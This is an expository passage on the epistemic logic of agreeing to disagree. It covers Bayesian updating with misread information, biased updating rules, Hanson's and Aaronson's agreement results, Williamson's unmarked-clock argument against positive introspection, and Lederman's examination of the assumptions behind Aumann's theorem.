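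Brandenburger and colleagues showed that any agent who misreads information behaves like a Bayesian who has a partition but the wrong prior. Their construction starts with an agent who has any possibility correspondence P, and treats each set R that the agent may consider possible as a signal. The new states are pairs (R, ω), and all pairs with the same R form a cell. The construction gives the pair (R, ω) the weight p(ω) if ω belongs to R and 0 otherwise, then rescales the weights to add up to 1. Conditionalising on the cell for R then produces exactly the probabilities the original agent had when it considered R possible.

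Geanakoplos applies this to the ozone example, in which the scientists notice gamma rays but not their absence. The weights are 1/2, 0, 1/2 and 1/2, which sum to 3/2, so we divide each by 3/2.

| Signal | Ozone layer | Prior that matches the scientists' beliefs | Correct prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| gamma rays | disintegrating | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| gamma rays | intact | 0 | 0 |
| none | disintegrating | 1/3 | 0 |
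| none | intact | 1/3 | 1/2 |

In this version the scientists reason correctly from a false theory. They think a disintegrating layer emits gamma rays only half the time, so when there are none, they still consider both possibilities equally likely.

The redescription reproduces only the scientists' beliefs after looking. Before looking, they gave disintegration a probability of 1/2, while the matching prior gives it 2/3. Changing the relative weights of the two signals does not remove the difference, because a Bayesian's posteriors average to the prior, and any weighted average of 1 and 1/2 is above 1/2 if both signals can occur. Someone who offered bets before the signal arrived could therefore tell the scientists from their Bayesian counterparts.

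The redescription also hides the cause of the error and its remedy. A Bayesian with the wrong prior needs data on how often disintegrating layers emit gamma rays, whereas the scientists only need to ask what the absence of gamma rays means. Geanakoplos prefers the original description because it explains how a mistaken prior could have arisen. Conditions such as truth and nestedness also show which errors are harmless, which would be hard to see from a list of wrong priors.

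Brandenburger and colleagues' converse, which turns different priors into errors under a common prior, uses a more artificial construction. It makes one copy of every state for each player and weights each player's copies by that player's own prior. Each player considers only their own copies possible, whichever copy is the true one. The players share a prior over all the copies, but a player violates the truth axiom whenever the true state is another player's copy. Without these violations, the construction could not reproduce every case of different priors. For example, with different priors, both players in Matching Pennies can be certain of winning, which is impossible if they share a prior and neither ever rules out the true state.

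An agent who miscalculates can be redescribed in the same way as one who misreads information. We treat each probability distribution the agent may reach as a signal, and choose a prior that yields that distribution when conditioned on the signal. Brandenburger and colleagues conclude that allowing miscalculation adds no new equilibria once players can misread information.

### Underreacting to a public signal

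Suppose Gina and Hugh both initially give a claim A a probability of 1/2. They watch a test that gives the right answer 75% of the time, whether A is true or false. A positive result is then three times as likely if A is true as if it is false, so its likelihood ratio is 3. Gina is a Bayesian, so after a positive result she multiplies her prior odds of 1 by this ratio. Her odds rise to 3, and her probability for A rises to 0.75.

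Hugh gives the evidence too little weight. He follows the rule

posterior odds = prior odds × (likelihood ratio)^c

with c = 1/2. His odds rise only to √3, or about 1.73, which gives A a probability of about 0.63. An agent with c = 1 is a Bayesian, and one with c above 1 overreacts.

Both saw the test, so the result is common knowledge. If they also know each other's rules, it is common knowledge that Gina's posterior is 0.75 and Hugh's is 0.63. They have the same prior and the same partition, and neither has ruled out the true state. Aumann's proof does not apply because it assumes that both posteriors come from conditionalisation. They can also bet. If Gina pays Hugh 70 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if A is true, she expects to gain 5 cents and he expects to gain about 7, but on average he loses 5.

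Hugh's error is easy to miss if we look only at A. A negative result lowers his probability to about 0.37, and since the two results are equally likely, his posteriors for A average to the prior of 1/2. His average posteriors differ from the prior for events that also involve the test result. The event that A is true and the result is positive has a prior probability of 0.375, but his average posterior for it is only about 0.32. By Fukuda's theorem, posteriors must come from conditionalisation if they average to the prior for every event, not only for A.

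If they repeat the test, and the results are independent given whether A is true, only the number of positive results minus the number of negative ones matters.

| Positive minus negative results | Gina's probability for A | Hugh's | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.15 |
| 4 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| 6 | 0.999 | 0.96 | 0.03 |

More evidence at first widens the disagreement and then closes it, because Hugh moves in the right direction but too slowly. His rule gives the same answer whether he processes the results one at a time or together, which is not true of every rule that underreacts. Someone who always moves halfway from the prior to the Bayesian posterior goes from 0.5 to 0.70 after processing two positive results together, but to about 0.73 after processing them one at a time.

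If Hugh had seen a result that Gina had not, she could still learn from his opinion. Knowing his rule, she could infer from his 0.63 that the result was positive. If she thought he was a Bayesian, she would conclude that he had seen weaker evidence than he had.

### When a biased rule amounts to a wrong model

A Bayesian who thinks the test is right only 63% of the time would have the same posteriors as Hugh. Economists call such a false belief about how signals arise a misspecified model. In *Behavioral Foundations of Model Misspecification*, Bohren and Hauser (2024) work out when a biased updating rule is equivalent to Bayesian updating with a misspecified model. They keep the agent's prior for the question of interest fixed and let only the beliefs about the signal be wrong.

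For a yes-or-no question, a rule that changes the agent's probability has such a representation exactly when the prior lies strictly between the lowest and highest posteriors the rule can produce. Otherwise, no beliefs about the signal could make the posteriors average to the prior. The ozone scientists fail this condition because their posterior for disintegration is never below the prior, so their redescription needed a different prior for the ozone layer itself. Someone who ignores base rates completely can also fail it. If A has a prior probability of 0.8 and the test is again right 75% of the time, this person ends up at 0.75 or 0.25, both below the prior.

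Bohren and Hauser find that many of the rules economists use satisfy the condition, but usually more than one model fits. If Hugh's test could also give an unclear result that left his probability at 1/2, his rule would not reveal how often he expected such a result. To single out a model, we also need a forecast, meaning the probability that the agent assigns in advance to each posterior it might end up with. The forecast must average to the prior, and the posteriors it allows for must be the ones that the rule can produce. If both conditions hold, exactly one model fits, apart from differences between signals that lead to the same posterior. When there are finitely many posteriors, the model's probability of reaching a given posterior if A is true is

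forecast probability of that posterior × posterior probability of A / prior probability of A

Suppose Hugh starts from 0.8 instead of 0.5. His posterior is then about 0.87 after a positive result and 0.70 after a negative one. These average to 0.8 only if he expects a positive result with probability 0.58. In the resulting model, the probability of a positive result if A is true is 0.58 × 0.87 / 0.8, or about 0.63, as before. But the true probability of a positive result is 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.65. Treated as a Bayesian with a wrong model, Hugh both mispredicts the result and misinterprets it. Bohren and Hauser call these mistakes prospective and retrospective bias. If he predicted the results correctly and knew his own rule, he would expect his probability to rise to 0.81 on average, but a Bayesian cannot expect his probability to change on average. When Hugh starts from 0.5, his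 forecast happens to be correct.

The distinction matters when people make decisions before receiving information, such as whether to pay for a test, and when they learn from one another. Matthew Rabin and Joel Schrag showed in 1999 that people with confirmation bias, who tend to read evidence as supporting what they already believe, can settle on a false conclusion. Bohren and Hauser translate a more general version of this bias into misspecified models and apply existing theorems about learning. They find that people who learn alone can still settle on a false conclusion. For people who learn from others, the outcome depends on both the forecast and the rule.

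### Groups that use different models

Mailath and Samuelson (2019), in *The Wisdom of a Confused Crowd*, regard different priors as a result of different models. For example, one stock analyst studies a firm's debts and profits, another studies past price movements, and each ignores what the other considers important. In their theory, each person knows from long experience how often an event occurs given the facts they consider relevant, and errs only in treating the other facts as irrelevant.

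In one example, two digits are each equally likely to be 0 or 1, and F is the event that both are 1. Someone who thinks only the first digit matters has found that F never occurs when that digit is 0 and occurs half the time when it is 1. If they see only the second digit, they give F a probability of 1/4 whatever that digit is, because it tells them nothing about the first. A Bayesian would give F a probability of 0 if the second digit is 0 and 1/2 if it is 1.

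We can add a second person who thinks that only the second digit matters, and show both digits to both people.

| Digits | First person's probability for F | Second person's | Correct probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When the digits differ, the two people disagree, and their disagreement is common knowledge if each knows how the other thinks. When both digits are 1, they both assign F a probability of 1/2 although F is certain, so any average of their opinions is also wrong.

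Mailath and Samuelson prove that unless the differences between people's models are trivial, exchanging opinions does not lead to common beliefs, and the correct probability often lies outside the range of the group's opinions. They also show that people end up with similar beliefs if their models have enough in common, even if each model has its peculiarities. If the members together have enough information, their average belief is close to the correct one, even when that information is widely dispersed. The important condition is that the models lead people to interpret the available information in sufficiently similar ways.

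### Hanson's would-be Bayesians

These models specify the mistake that people make, whereas Hanson's *For Bayesian Wannabes, Are Disagreements Not About Information?* (2003) allows almost any mistake. It models two agents who have a common prior and want to be Bayesians but lack the computing power. Their errors can vary from state to state in any way, provided that the agents' beliefs about those errors satisfy a few simple conditions. If the agents agree to disagree about any quantity, they must also agree to disagree about an average error.

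Hanson's argument is simplest when the agents have exact common knowledge that agent 1's estimate of a quantity X exceeds agent 2's by at least α.

1. Define an agent's error at a state as its estimate minus the estimate that a Bayesian with the same prior and information would make.
2. Let R be the cell of the meet that contains the true state. R is a union of each agent's cells, so the Bayesian estimates for both agents have the same average over R, namely the expected value of X given R. The gap between their actual estimates must therefore come from their errors. Over R, agent 1's average error exceeds agent 2's by at least α.
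3. Each agent believes that its own average error over R is zero. An agent who thought it overestimated X by 0.1 on average could expect to do better by lowering its estimates by 0.1.
4. Agent 1 infers from steps 2 and 3 that agent 2's average error is at most −α. Agent 2 believes that this error is zero. They therefore disagree by at least α about agent 2's average error.
5. This average is a single number that does not depend on which state in R is the true one. With enough computing power, one could calculate it from the prior, the partitions and the agents' methods, so private information about the state is irrelevant to it.

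After a positive result, Gina's average error is zero and Hugh's is about −0.12. If Hugh believes that his own average error is zero, he must conclude that Gina overestimates by about 0.12 on average. They could resolve the disagreement by going through the calculation together, without learning anything more about A.

Hanson's thesis *Four Puzzles in Information and Politics* gives an earlier version of the argument, in which two people value a gold coin. They agree on its height, its radius and the price of gold, but arrive at different values because they use different approximations of π. Hanson concludes that every persistent disagreement between such agents can be traced to a disagreement of this kind about calculation, unless their priors differ or they fail to meet the conditions.

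Step 2 requires the common prior. If the agents had different priors, their Bayesian estimates could have different averages over R even if neither made an error. As with misread information, one cannot tell from the posteriors alone whether an agent has a different prior or has made an error.

Step 3 requires agents to consider themselves right on average in the cases where they disagree, not just overall. In the example with two digits, the first person says 1/2 whenever the first digit is 1, and F then occurs half the time, so this estimate is right on average. But when the second person says 0, F never occurs. The first person could discover this by checking those cases separately, but has no reason to do so while convinced that the second digit is irrelevant. Someone who has never made this check has little basis for claiming an average error of zero in cases of disagreement.

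The argument can tolerate some uncertainty about whether the agents really do agree to disagree. Suppose that when either agent thinks they do, this is true with probability at least p, where p is at least 1/2, and that X can vary over a range of width Δ. If the other conditions hold exactly, the disagreement about the average error is at least

pα − 2(1 − p)Δ

When the agents are estimating a probability, Δ is 1. If p is 0.95 and their original disagreement is 0.3, they must disagree about the average error by at least 0.185. If the original disagreement is 0.1, the formula gives a negative number, which sets no useful minimum. For small disagreements, the formula therefore gives a useful minimum only if the agents are almost certain of their positions.

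Private information may also be relevant in step 5. Someone who can calculate the average error doesn't need it, but Hanson's agents may be unable to do that calculation. They might instead estimate the average error from experience, such as how often each of them has been right, and their experiences may differ. The 2003 article partly answers this objection by showing that the agents also agree that one agent's estimate of the average error is the same at every state, so differences in experience cannot sustain the disagreement on that agent's side.

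The theorem does not show that disagreements about calculation are irrational. Hanson's thesis leaves this open, since a method may suit one agent's computing equipment better than another's. In *Are Disagreements Honest?*, Cowen and Hanson (2004) argue that people should be reluctant to persist in such disagreements. A person's estimate depends on a style of analysis, on assumptions and on recent thoughts, and someone who does not know which of these are most reliable should want to average over many. Another person's opinion helps with this even if that person has no additional evidence. But people tend to trust their own methods. Cowen and Hanson cite a survey in which 94% of university professors thought they were better at their jobs than their average colleague.

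### How much communication agreement takes

Even people who never miscalculate might take too long to reach agreement. With finitely many cells, an exchange of opinions between Bayesians always ends, but the bound on its length grows with the number of cells. If Alice knows the answers to 100 yes-or-no questions, she has 2¹⁰⁰ cells, and she could not make that many announcements in a lifetime.

Scott Aaronson proved in *The Complexity of Agreement* (2005) that approximate agreement takes far less communication than exact agreement. If Alice and Bob want their estimates to differ by at most ε, except with some small probability δ, they need at most about 1/(δε²) messages, however much each of them knows.

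To see why, suppose Alice announces that her probability for an event is a, and Bob then updates his to b. Given only that Alice said a, the probability of the event is a. Bob knows this and more, so the values that b might take average to a. Averaged over all states, b² therefore exceeds a² by the average of (b − a)². If b and a differ by more than ε with probability at least δ, this average is at least δε². The same holds when Bob announces b and Alice updates. The average squared estimate rises by at least δε² with every announcement that leaves them this far apart. Since it cannot exceed 1, this can happen at most 1/(δε²) times.

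If ε and δ are both 0.1, the limit is 1,000 announcements. Alice and Bob need not state exact figures, because messages of a few bits are enough. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis constructed exchanges in which two people repeat different figures as many times as we like before agreeing. The limit implies that the longer such an exchange lasts, the smaller the difference between the figures must be, or the less probable the states in which it happens. *Agreeing to disagree politically* points out that the limit assumes the messages are the only new information the agents receive.

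The proof also yields a test of whether people exchange opinions as Bayesians with a common prior would. Since the possible values of b average to a, the best public forecast of Bob's next estimate is the figure Alice just announced. Cowen and Hanson describe two people guessing the age of a car. John says six years and Mary says three. Mary can usually predict that John's next guess will be above three, which suggests that he is not fully using the information in her guess. According to Cowen and Hanson, people can predict the direction of each other's opinions this way in everyday life and in laboratory experiments.

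A short conversation may still require an enormous amount of calculation. To work out what an announcement implies, Bob has to consider what Alice would have said at every state he thinks possible, and the number of states can double with each additional fact. Aaronson therefore also constructed a procedure in which agents estimate what announcements imply by random sampling. Nobody who examined the agents' knowledge and a transcript of their conversation could distinguish them from perfect Bayesians. The procedure's running time does not grow exponentially with the number of facts, so the amount people know is not in itself an insurmountable obstacle. But the running time does grow exponentially with 1/ε⁶, which is a million when ε is 0.1, so the procedure is far too slow to use in practice.

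Aran Nayebi extended this approach in 2025 to agreement between humans and AI systems. In his model, any number of agents try to reach approximate agreement, with high probability, on many objectives at once. He proved a lower bound on the communication required, which grows with the number of agents and objectives and which more computing power cannot reduce. He concludes that making AI systems agree with people about all human values at once is intractable, and that people would have to prioritize a smaller set of objectives.

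## Must a rational agent's knowledge form a partition?

Economists mostly treated departures from the partition model as mistakes, like the ozone scientists' failure to notice the absence of gamma rays. In *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000), the philosopher Timothy Williamson argued that some are not mistakes, because even a perfect reasoner with human eyesight cannot always tell what it knows. The dispute that followed also concerns Bayesian updating, since it is unclear what an agent should condition on when the things it might learn overlap.

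Gallow (2018), in *Updating for Externalists*, calls the two sides internalists and externalists. Internalists hold that whenever e is your total evidence, your evidence includes the fact that e is your total evidence, and externalists deny this. If evidence is always true, internalism is equivalent to negative introspection, and so to the partition model.

### A red wall and a white wall

Gallow takes the main example against negative introspection from Williamson. You are looking at a wall that appears red. In the good case, the wall is red and the light is white. In the bad case, the wall is white, but a red lamp is shining on it and you have no reason to suspect this.

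In the good case, you know by looking that the wall is red, so you can rule out the bad case. In the bad case, you do not know that the wall is red, because it isn't. But you do not know that you lack this knowledge, because for all you know you are in the good case, where you would have it. So

P(good) = {good} and P(bad) = {good, bad}

The ozone scientists had the same possibility correspondence, but they could correct their mistake by noticing which states they considered possible. You cannot do this in the bad case, because you would have to notice that you have failed to rule it out, and everything seems to you just as it would if you had ruled it out.

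Internalists can reply that in both cases you know only that the wall looks red. Whichever case you are in, you then consider both possible, which gives a partition. But this means you can never learn the colour of a wall by looking at it, and we could describe a similar bad case for almost anything people learn through their senses. As Gallow puts it, "skepticism looms". Applied models avoid this by leaving out the bad case, but then they cannot represent someone who is deceived. If people can be deceived and can still learn ordinary facts by looking, negative introspection fails. Positive introspection still holds in both cases.

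### The unmarked clock

The traditional counterexamples to positive introspection involve people who underrate themselves. In one, an examinee has forgotten the lessons in which he learned some history, and he answers questions correctly while thinking he is guessing. Williamson (2013), in *Very Improbable Knowing*, accepts that the examinee may know the answers without knowing that he knows them. But an opponent can deny that the examinee knows the answers, so Williamson prefers an argument that does not depend on such judgments.

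You glance at a distant clock that has one hand and no markings. The hand can point to any of 60 positions, numbered 0 to 59, and is in fact at 23. Your eyesight is good enough to place it within two steps of its true position. (These numbers come from a reply to Williamson, *Random and Systematic Error in the Puzzle of the Unmarked Clock*.) Gallow presents the argument as a conflict between three claims, which in this case are:

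1. The strongest thing you learn about the position is that it is between 21 and 25, inclusive.
2. You know that if the hand is at 25, you do not know that it is at most 25.
3. If you know something, you know that you know it.

You know that the hand is at most 25, so by positive introspection you know that you know this. You also know that you would not know it if the hand were at 25. It follows that the hand is not at 25, and since the model assumes that you know whatever follows from what you know, you know that it is at most 24. This contradicts the first claim. If you also knew the corresponding facts about 24 and 23, you could exclude those positions too, even though the hand is at 23.

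The first claim is only that your eyesight is useful but imperfect. The second rests on what Williamson calls a margin for error. If the hand were at 25 and you believed it was at most 25, you would be right only by luck, because you cannot tell 25 from 26 and could easily have believed the same with the hand at 26. You can know this about your own eyesight. Williamson therefore gives up the third claim, positive introspection.

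Williamson's critics have mainly attacked the margin for error. They object that it requires either an implausible reading of the idea that knowledge must be safe from error, or assumptions like those that generate the paradox of the heap. In *Are We Luminous?*, Srinivasan (2013) defends it against these objections. One could also blame the assumption that you know everything that follows from what you know. Williamson replies that "bad logic cannot compensate for bad eyesight", so an agent who reasons perfectly is in the same position here as the rest of us.

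### How improbable knowledge can be

In Williamson's model of the clock, P(w) is the set of positions at most two steps from the true position w. All positions have the same prior probability, and the probability of an event on your evidence is its probability given everything you know. When the hand is at 23, you consider five positions possible and give each a probability of 1/5.

| Event | Positions at which you know it | Probability at 23 that you know it |
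|---|---|---|
| The hand is between 21 and 25 | 23 | 1/5 |
| The hand is between 20 and 26 | 22, 23, 24 | 3/5 |
| The hand is between 19 and 27 | 21, 22, 23, 24, 25 | 1 |

When the hand is at 23, you know all three events. But you would know that the hand is between 21 and 25 only if it were at exactly 23, and the probability of that on your evidence is 1/5. So you know that the hand is between 21 and 25 even though, on your evidence, you probably do not know it.

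In general, if you can place the hand within h steps, the probability that you know the strongest thing you know about its position is 1/(2h + 1). We can make this probability as small as we like by dividing the dial into more positions while your eyesight stays the same. If you can place the hand within two minutes and the dial has 3,600 positions, h is 120 and the probability is 1/241, or about 0.4%. You can also know that the probability is this low, because it is no higher at any other position.

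Each further level of knowledge widens the margin of error by two steps on the 60-position clock. You know that the hand is within two steps of 23, you know that you know that it is within four, and so on. At the fifteenth level, you know only that the hand is somewhere on the dial.

Williamson identifies evidence with knowledge, but little depends on this. If evidence had its own margin of error, h*, the probability that you know would be 1/(2h* + 1). The model also unrealistically treats the margin for error as known exactly. Suppose instead that, for all you know, your margin may be larger or smaller than it is, and that both are equally likely. If it were larger, you would not know the strongest thing you actually know about the hand, but if it were smaller, you might. If it were unchanged, the earlier calculation would apply, giving a probability below 1/2. Overall, the probability that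 you know is then at most 1/2. This result is weaker, but positive introspection still fails.

The table also shows that the effect is limited. Someone who claims only that the hand is between 19 and 27 knows this and knows that they know it. The probabilities are low only for claims that are nearly as precise as their eyesight allows.

### Defending positive introspection

According to Gallow, Robert Stalnaker and Bernhard Salow keep positive introspection and reject the second claim, about what you would know if the hand were at 25. To see how this could be right, we can have each state also specify where the hand appears to be. Stalnaker compares a person who knows something to a measuring instrument, which carries information as long as conditions are normal. Suppose the hand appears to be at 23, and in normal conditions it is within two steps of where it appears to be. Then in every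 normal state in which it appears to be at 23, you know that it is between 21 and 25. In one of those states it is really at 25, and there you know that it is at most 25.

States with the same appearance now form a cell, provided conditions are normal. If conditions may be abnormal, you can be deceived, as with the wall, so negative introspection fails but positive introspection survives. *Random and Systematic Error* makes a related objection, that Williamson's argument needs non-standard assumptions about what looks like ordinary observational error. In his model, the range of positions you consider possible is always centred on your true position, whereas a real measurement is usually a little off.

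Williamson replies to similar critics that two positions you cannot tell apart may still look different in ways you cannot detect. If you cannot tell whether the hand appears to be at 23 or at 24, the same argument applies to appearances instead of positions. Stalnaker can answer that knowing that you know does not require a second, inward observation. On his view, the state of mind that carries information about the hand also carries, in normal conditions, the information that it does so. The disagreement is therefore about what knowledge is, and a better description of the clock would not settle it. *Knowledge from Probability* (2021) makes this explicit with a single model of evidence and of how normal each state is. The model allows two natural definitions of knowledge, one that preserves positive introspection and another for those who follow Williamson.

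Dokic and Égré (2009) argue in *Margin for error and the transparency of knowledge* that Williamson confuses different kinds of knowledge. On their account, the margin-for-error principle applies to what you know by sight, while positive introspection applies to what you know by reflection, so both principles can be true.

Kevin Dorst argued in 2019 that giving up positive introspection has absurd consequences. When the hand is at 23, you know that it is between 21 and 25, but you consider it possible that you don't know this. The hand is between 21 and 25 in every state you consider possible, including those in which you don't know that it is. So you know that if you don't know that the hand is between 21 and 25, it is between 21 and 25. Nobody would say this, and defenders of positive introspection can explain why, since on their view nobody is ever in this position.

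Dan Greco objects to any theory of knowledge that implies people have much less common knowledge than economists and linguists assume. Common knowledge requires people to know that they know things at every level, so a theory on which such knowledge stops at some level has this implication. Lederman replies in his thesis, *Uncommon Knowledge*, that models with common knowledge are useful simplifications and do not show what people really know. He thinks simpler and more familiar psychological patterns explain the same behaviour better.

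Lederman also discusses Stalnaker's claim that endless levels of belief place no special burden on the mind. Stalnaker points out that people tacitly believe, for every x above 2,000, that no human being weighs more than x pounds. He thinks it would be harder to believe something at six levels but not at the seventh, because one would have to represent the possibility that distinguishes the seventh level from the sixth. Lederman answers that people leave many possibilities open without representing them. For every number above 100 trillion, he leaves open that there are exactly that many stars, though he has never thought about most of these numbers.

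### What to condition on

If P does not form a partition, a Bayesian has to decide what to condition on. Greaves and Wallace (2006), in *Justifying conditionalization*, proved that conditionalising maximises expected accuracy, where accuracy measures how close an agent's probabilities are to the truth. Schoenfield (2017), in *Conditionalization Does Not (in General) Maximize Expected Accuracy*, points out that their proof assumes that the propositions the agent might learn form a partition and that the agent is certain that whatever it learns is true. Together, these assumptions mean that the agent learns one of these propositions, E, exactly when E is true.

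In one of Schoenfield's examples, you are about to turn on the radio and may learn that it is raining in Singapore, but it may also be raining there without your learning it. Suppose the probability of rain is 1/2, and if it is raining, you have an even chance of hearing about it. Otherwise you learn nothing. We can measure inaccuracy by the squared difference between your probability for rain and the truth, which is 1 if it is raining and 0 if not.

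| What you condition on | Probability of rain if you hear of rain | If you hear nothing | Expected inaccuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| What you learned | 1 | 1/2 | 3/16 |
| The fact that you learned it | 1 | 1/3 | 1/6 |

You do better by also treating the silence as evidence. Schoenfield proves that this holds for any measure of accuracy under which the expected accuracy calculated from a probability distribution is highest for that distribution itself.

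1. Group the states by the strongest proposition you learn in them. You learn exactly one strongest proposition in each state (a trivial one if you learn nothing), so the groups form a partition even if the propositions overlap.
2. A plan for updating can depend only on what you learn, so it must give you the same probabilities throughout each group.
3. For each group, the most accurate choice in expectation is the prior conditioned on that group. Since this is true of every group, these choices make up the best plan.

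The group for E is the event that you learned E, so the best plan is to condition on having learned E. Matthias Hild recommended such a rule in 1998. This rule also gives the right answer in the Monty Hall puzzle.

Externalists, however, think the rule is too demanding, because it requires you to be certain that you learned E whenever you learn E. In the bad case with the wall, you learn only that you are in the good case or the bad one. You never learn just this in the good case, so the rule requires you to become certain that you are being deceived. With the clock, you learn that the hand is between 21 and 25 only when it is at 23, so the rule requires you to become certain that it is at 23. This plan is very accurate, but you would need better eyesight to follow it.

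Conditioning on E itself has a different drawback. Gallow, following Salow, objects that it lets people deliberately delude themselves. He describes an experiment with four states, which we can take to be equally likely. In states 1 and 2 you learn only that the state is 1, 2 or 3, and in states 3 and 4 you learn only that it is 2, 3 or 4. The event {2, 3} has prior probability 1/2, but conditioning on what you learn raises this to 2/3 in every state. Someone who wanted to believe that the state was 2 or 3 could run the experiment just to become more confident that it was. If you condition instead on having learned what you learned, the probability stays at 1/2.

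Internalists deny that such experiments are possible. In another of Gallow's examples, someone has hidden a ball under one of three cups, and you hope to sneak a look under one of them. You might learn that the ball is not under cup 1, or that it is not under cup 2, and these propositions overlap. But an internalist would say you also learn how your probabilities have changed. You cannot become certain only that the ball is not under cup 1 and also certain only that it is not under cup 2, so your full evidence does form a partition.

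Schoenfield notes that this assumes a lot about experience. A radio reporter with a British accent might stress the word "raining" and pause before "Singapore". You could learn these details of your experience, but you could also hear them without noticing. To guarantee a partition, you would have to be certain in advance that you would notice every such detail you could learn.

### Plans that an agent can carry out

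To conclude from Schoenfield's theorem that it is rational to condition on having learned E, one must assume that rational updating is whatever maximises expected accuracy. She does not defend this assumption. She concludes that people who accept it must also accept a principle similar to positive introspection, though one that applies only once, and that people who reject such principles must give up much of the programme of deriving rules of rationality from accuracy.

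Aaron Bronfman suggests considering only plans that the agent can competently execute. Schoenfield objects that this makes rationality depend on the agent in odd ways, especially if the restriction is based on the agent's beliefs about its own abilities. Suppose you believe, reasonably but wrongly, that you will be certain your child is the best player on the team whatever you see. If only plans you think you can follow count, rationality would require you to be certain of this even when you can see that your child is mediocre. Schoenfield also argues that an ideal reasoner who learns E can condition on having learned E as easily as on E itself. This argument is convincing if the only limits we set aside are limits on reasoning. But the problem with the clock comes from limits on what you can see, which better reasoning would not remove.

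Gallow also restricts the choice of plans. His rule has the highest expected accuracy among the plans that externalists should regard as available, and it agrees with conditionalisation whenever the possible evidence forms a partition. Zendejas Medina (2023), in *Just As Planned*, defends conditionalisation itself. He observes that the accuracy argument and David Lewis's argument from betting losses both seem to imply that nobody can rationally be uncertain what their evidence is. To avoid this, he reconsiders which plans should be compared in these arguments. He counts a plan as admissible only if a rational agent who has learned the relevant evidence will then carry out the best plan it can act on. This excludes plans that depend on facts the agent cannot recognise when the time comes.

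According to the betting argument, anyone who does not plan to conditionalise can be led by their own judgments to accept bets that may lose money and cannot win any. A speaker at the Jowett Society (2018) in Oxford argued that this argument conflicts with externalism, because a plan rules out such bets only if it meets two constraints, transparency and reflectiveness. Nilanjan Das has defended the same conclusion in print, and thinks it casts doubt on using betting losses to justify updating rules.

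Isaacs and Russell argue in *Updating without evidence* that accuracy sometimes favours planning to conditionalise even though the agent's beliefs do not perfectly track any non-trivial fact, and sometimes favours a plan that does not amount to conditionalising on any information. Dorst proposed in 2020 that agents may be uncertain what their evidence supports, provided they would still always prefer using free evidence to ignoring it. Geanakoplos's theorem on when information never hurts shows that agents can meet this condition without a partition. Dorst's condition allows the ozone scientists' pattern of information but not Dora's, which leads her to accept losing bets.

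Horowitz (2025), in *Plans, Learning, and Deferring*, argues that plans are the wrong thing to evaluate. We naturally judge a plan by the results of carrying it out, so our judgement depends on more than the evidence. Suppose a friend is buying either a red or a spotted salamander and will make your belief about its colour true. If you are undecided, she will toss a coin. Once you learn that she is buying a salamander, it seems reasonable to give each colour probability 1/2. But a plan to be certain that it is red would guarantee that you were right. Horowitz concludes that conditionalising is a bad plan but a good disposition, since we can judge a disposition from outside by whether a person's response to what they have learned fits their earlier beliefs.

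The salamander case is unusual because your belief affects the fact it is about, unlike in the clock case. Still, Horowitz's distinction explains why Schoenfield's theorem can be correct yet unconvincing as advice. When you make the plan, you know that you will learn "between 21 and 25" only if the hand is at 23, but you may not be able to tell that this is what you have learned when you look at the clock.

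### What Aumann's proof takes for granted

Whether rational people can lack introspection, or be unsure whether others have it, also affects what we can conclude from disagreement. Lederman shows that Aumann's proof assumes common knowledge of four things: that everyone has the same prior, updates by conditionalisation, has positive introspection, and updates only on truths. For each assumption, he constructs a case in which it holds at the true state but is not common knowledge, and people with the same prior agree to disagree.

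His simplest example has six states and two people called Evens and Odds. Evens's cells are {1, 2}, {3, 4} and {5, 6}, and Odds's are {1, 2, 3} and {4, 5, 6}. Evens always has the same prior, but Odds's prior depends on the state.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evens's prior, and Odds's in states 1 to 3 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| Odds's prior in states 4 to 6 | 1/9 | 1/9 | 1/9 | 1/9 | 4/9 | 1/9 |

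Let E = {2, 4, 6}. Each of Evens's cells contains one even number and one odd number, so Evens always gives E probability 1/2. In states 1 to 3, Odds gives E probability 1/3, because one of the three states is in E. In states 4 to 6, Odds uses the other prior and gives E probability (1/9 + 1/9)/(1/9 + 4/9 + 1/9) = 1/3. Each agent's posterior is the same in every state, so both posteriors are common knowledge.

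Suppose the true state is 1. Evens and Odds then have the same prior, and both know it. But Odds considers state 3 possible, and in state 3 Evens would consider state 4 possible, where their priors differ. So Odds does not know that Evens knows that they share a prior. Aumann's proof uses a single prior to average Odds's posteriors over both cells. If Odds had kept the uniform prior in states 4 to 6, the posterior there would have been 2/3 and the average 1/2, equal to Evens's posterior.

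In another of Lederman's examples, two people have the same prior as each other in every state, so it is common knowledge that they share one. They still agree to disagree, because it is not common knowledge which prior it is. Lederman argues that even perfectly rational people may not know which prior is the rational one, since this may depend on physical facts that they have yet to discover. Even if it does not, they may be no more certain of it than of an unproved conjecture in mathematics.

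The example for positive introspection uses a margin for error. An experimenter rolls an eight-sided die to choose what to show Clarisse, who cannot detect differences of less than 0.6 cm in height or width. For six of the outcomes, the experimenter shows her a rectangle at a distance.

| Rectangle shown (cm) | Rectangles Clarisse considers possible (cm) |
|---|---|
| 10 × 10 | 10 × 10, 10.5 × 10.5 |
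| 10 × 11 | 10 × 11, 10.5 × 10.5 |
| 10.5 × 10.5 | 10 × 10, 10 × 11, 10.5 × 10.5, 11 × 10.5 |
| 11 × 10.5 | 10.5 × 10.5, 11 × 10.5, 11.5 × 10, 11.5 × 11 |
| 11.5 × 10 | 11 × 10.5, 11.5 × 10 |
| 11.5 × 11 | 11 × 10.5, 11.5 × 11 |

In the other two outcomes, the experimenter shows a 10 × 10 or a 10.5 × 10.5 rectangle with a card saying that it is one of these two. Let A be the event that the rectangle is neither 10.5 × 10.5 nor 11 × 10.5. In every outcome, half of the possibilities Clarisse leaves open belong to A, so she gives it probability 1/2. Walter knows how the experiment works but not what Clarisse sees. He gives A probability 5/8, and it is common knowledge that they disagree.

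If the experimenter shows a card, Clarisse has full introspection. She and Walter still agree to disagree, because Walter cannot rule out the outcomes in which she would lack it. Similarly, two people who believe only truths can agree to disagree if one of them thinks the other might be mistaken.

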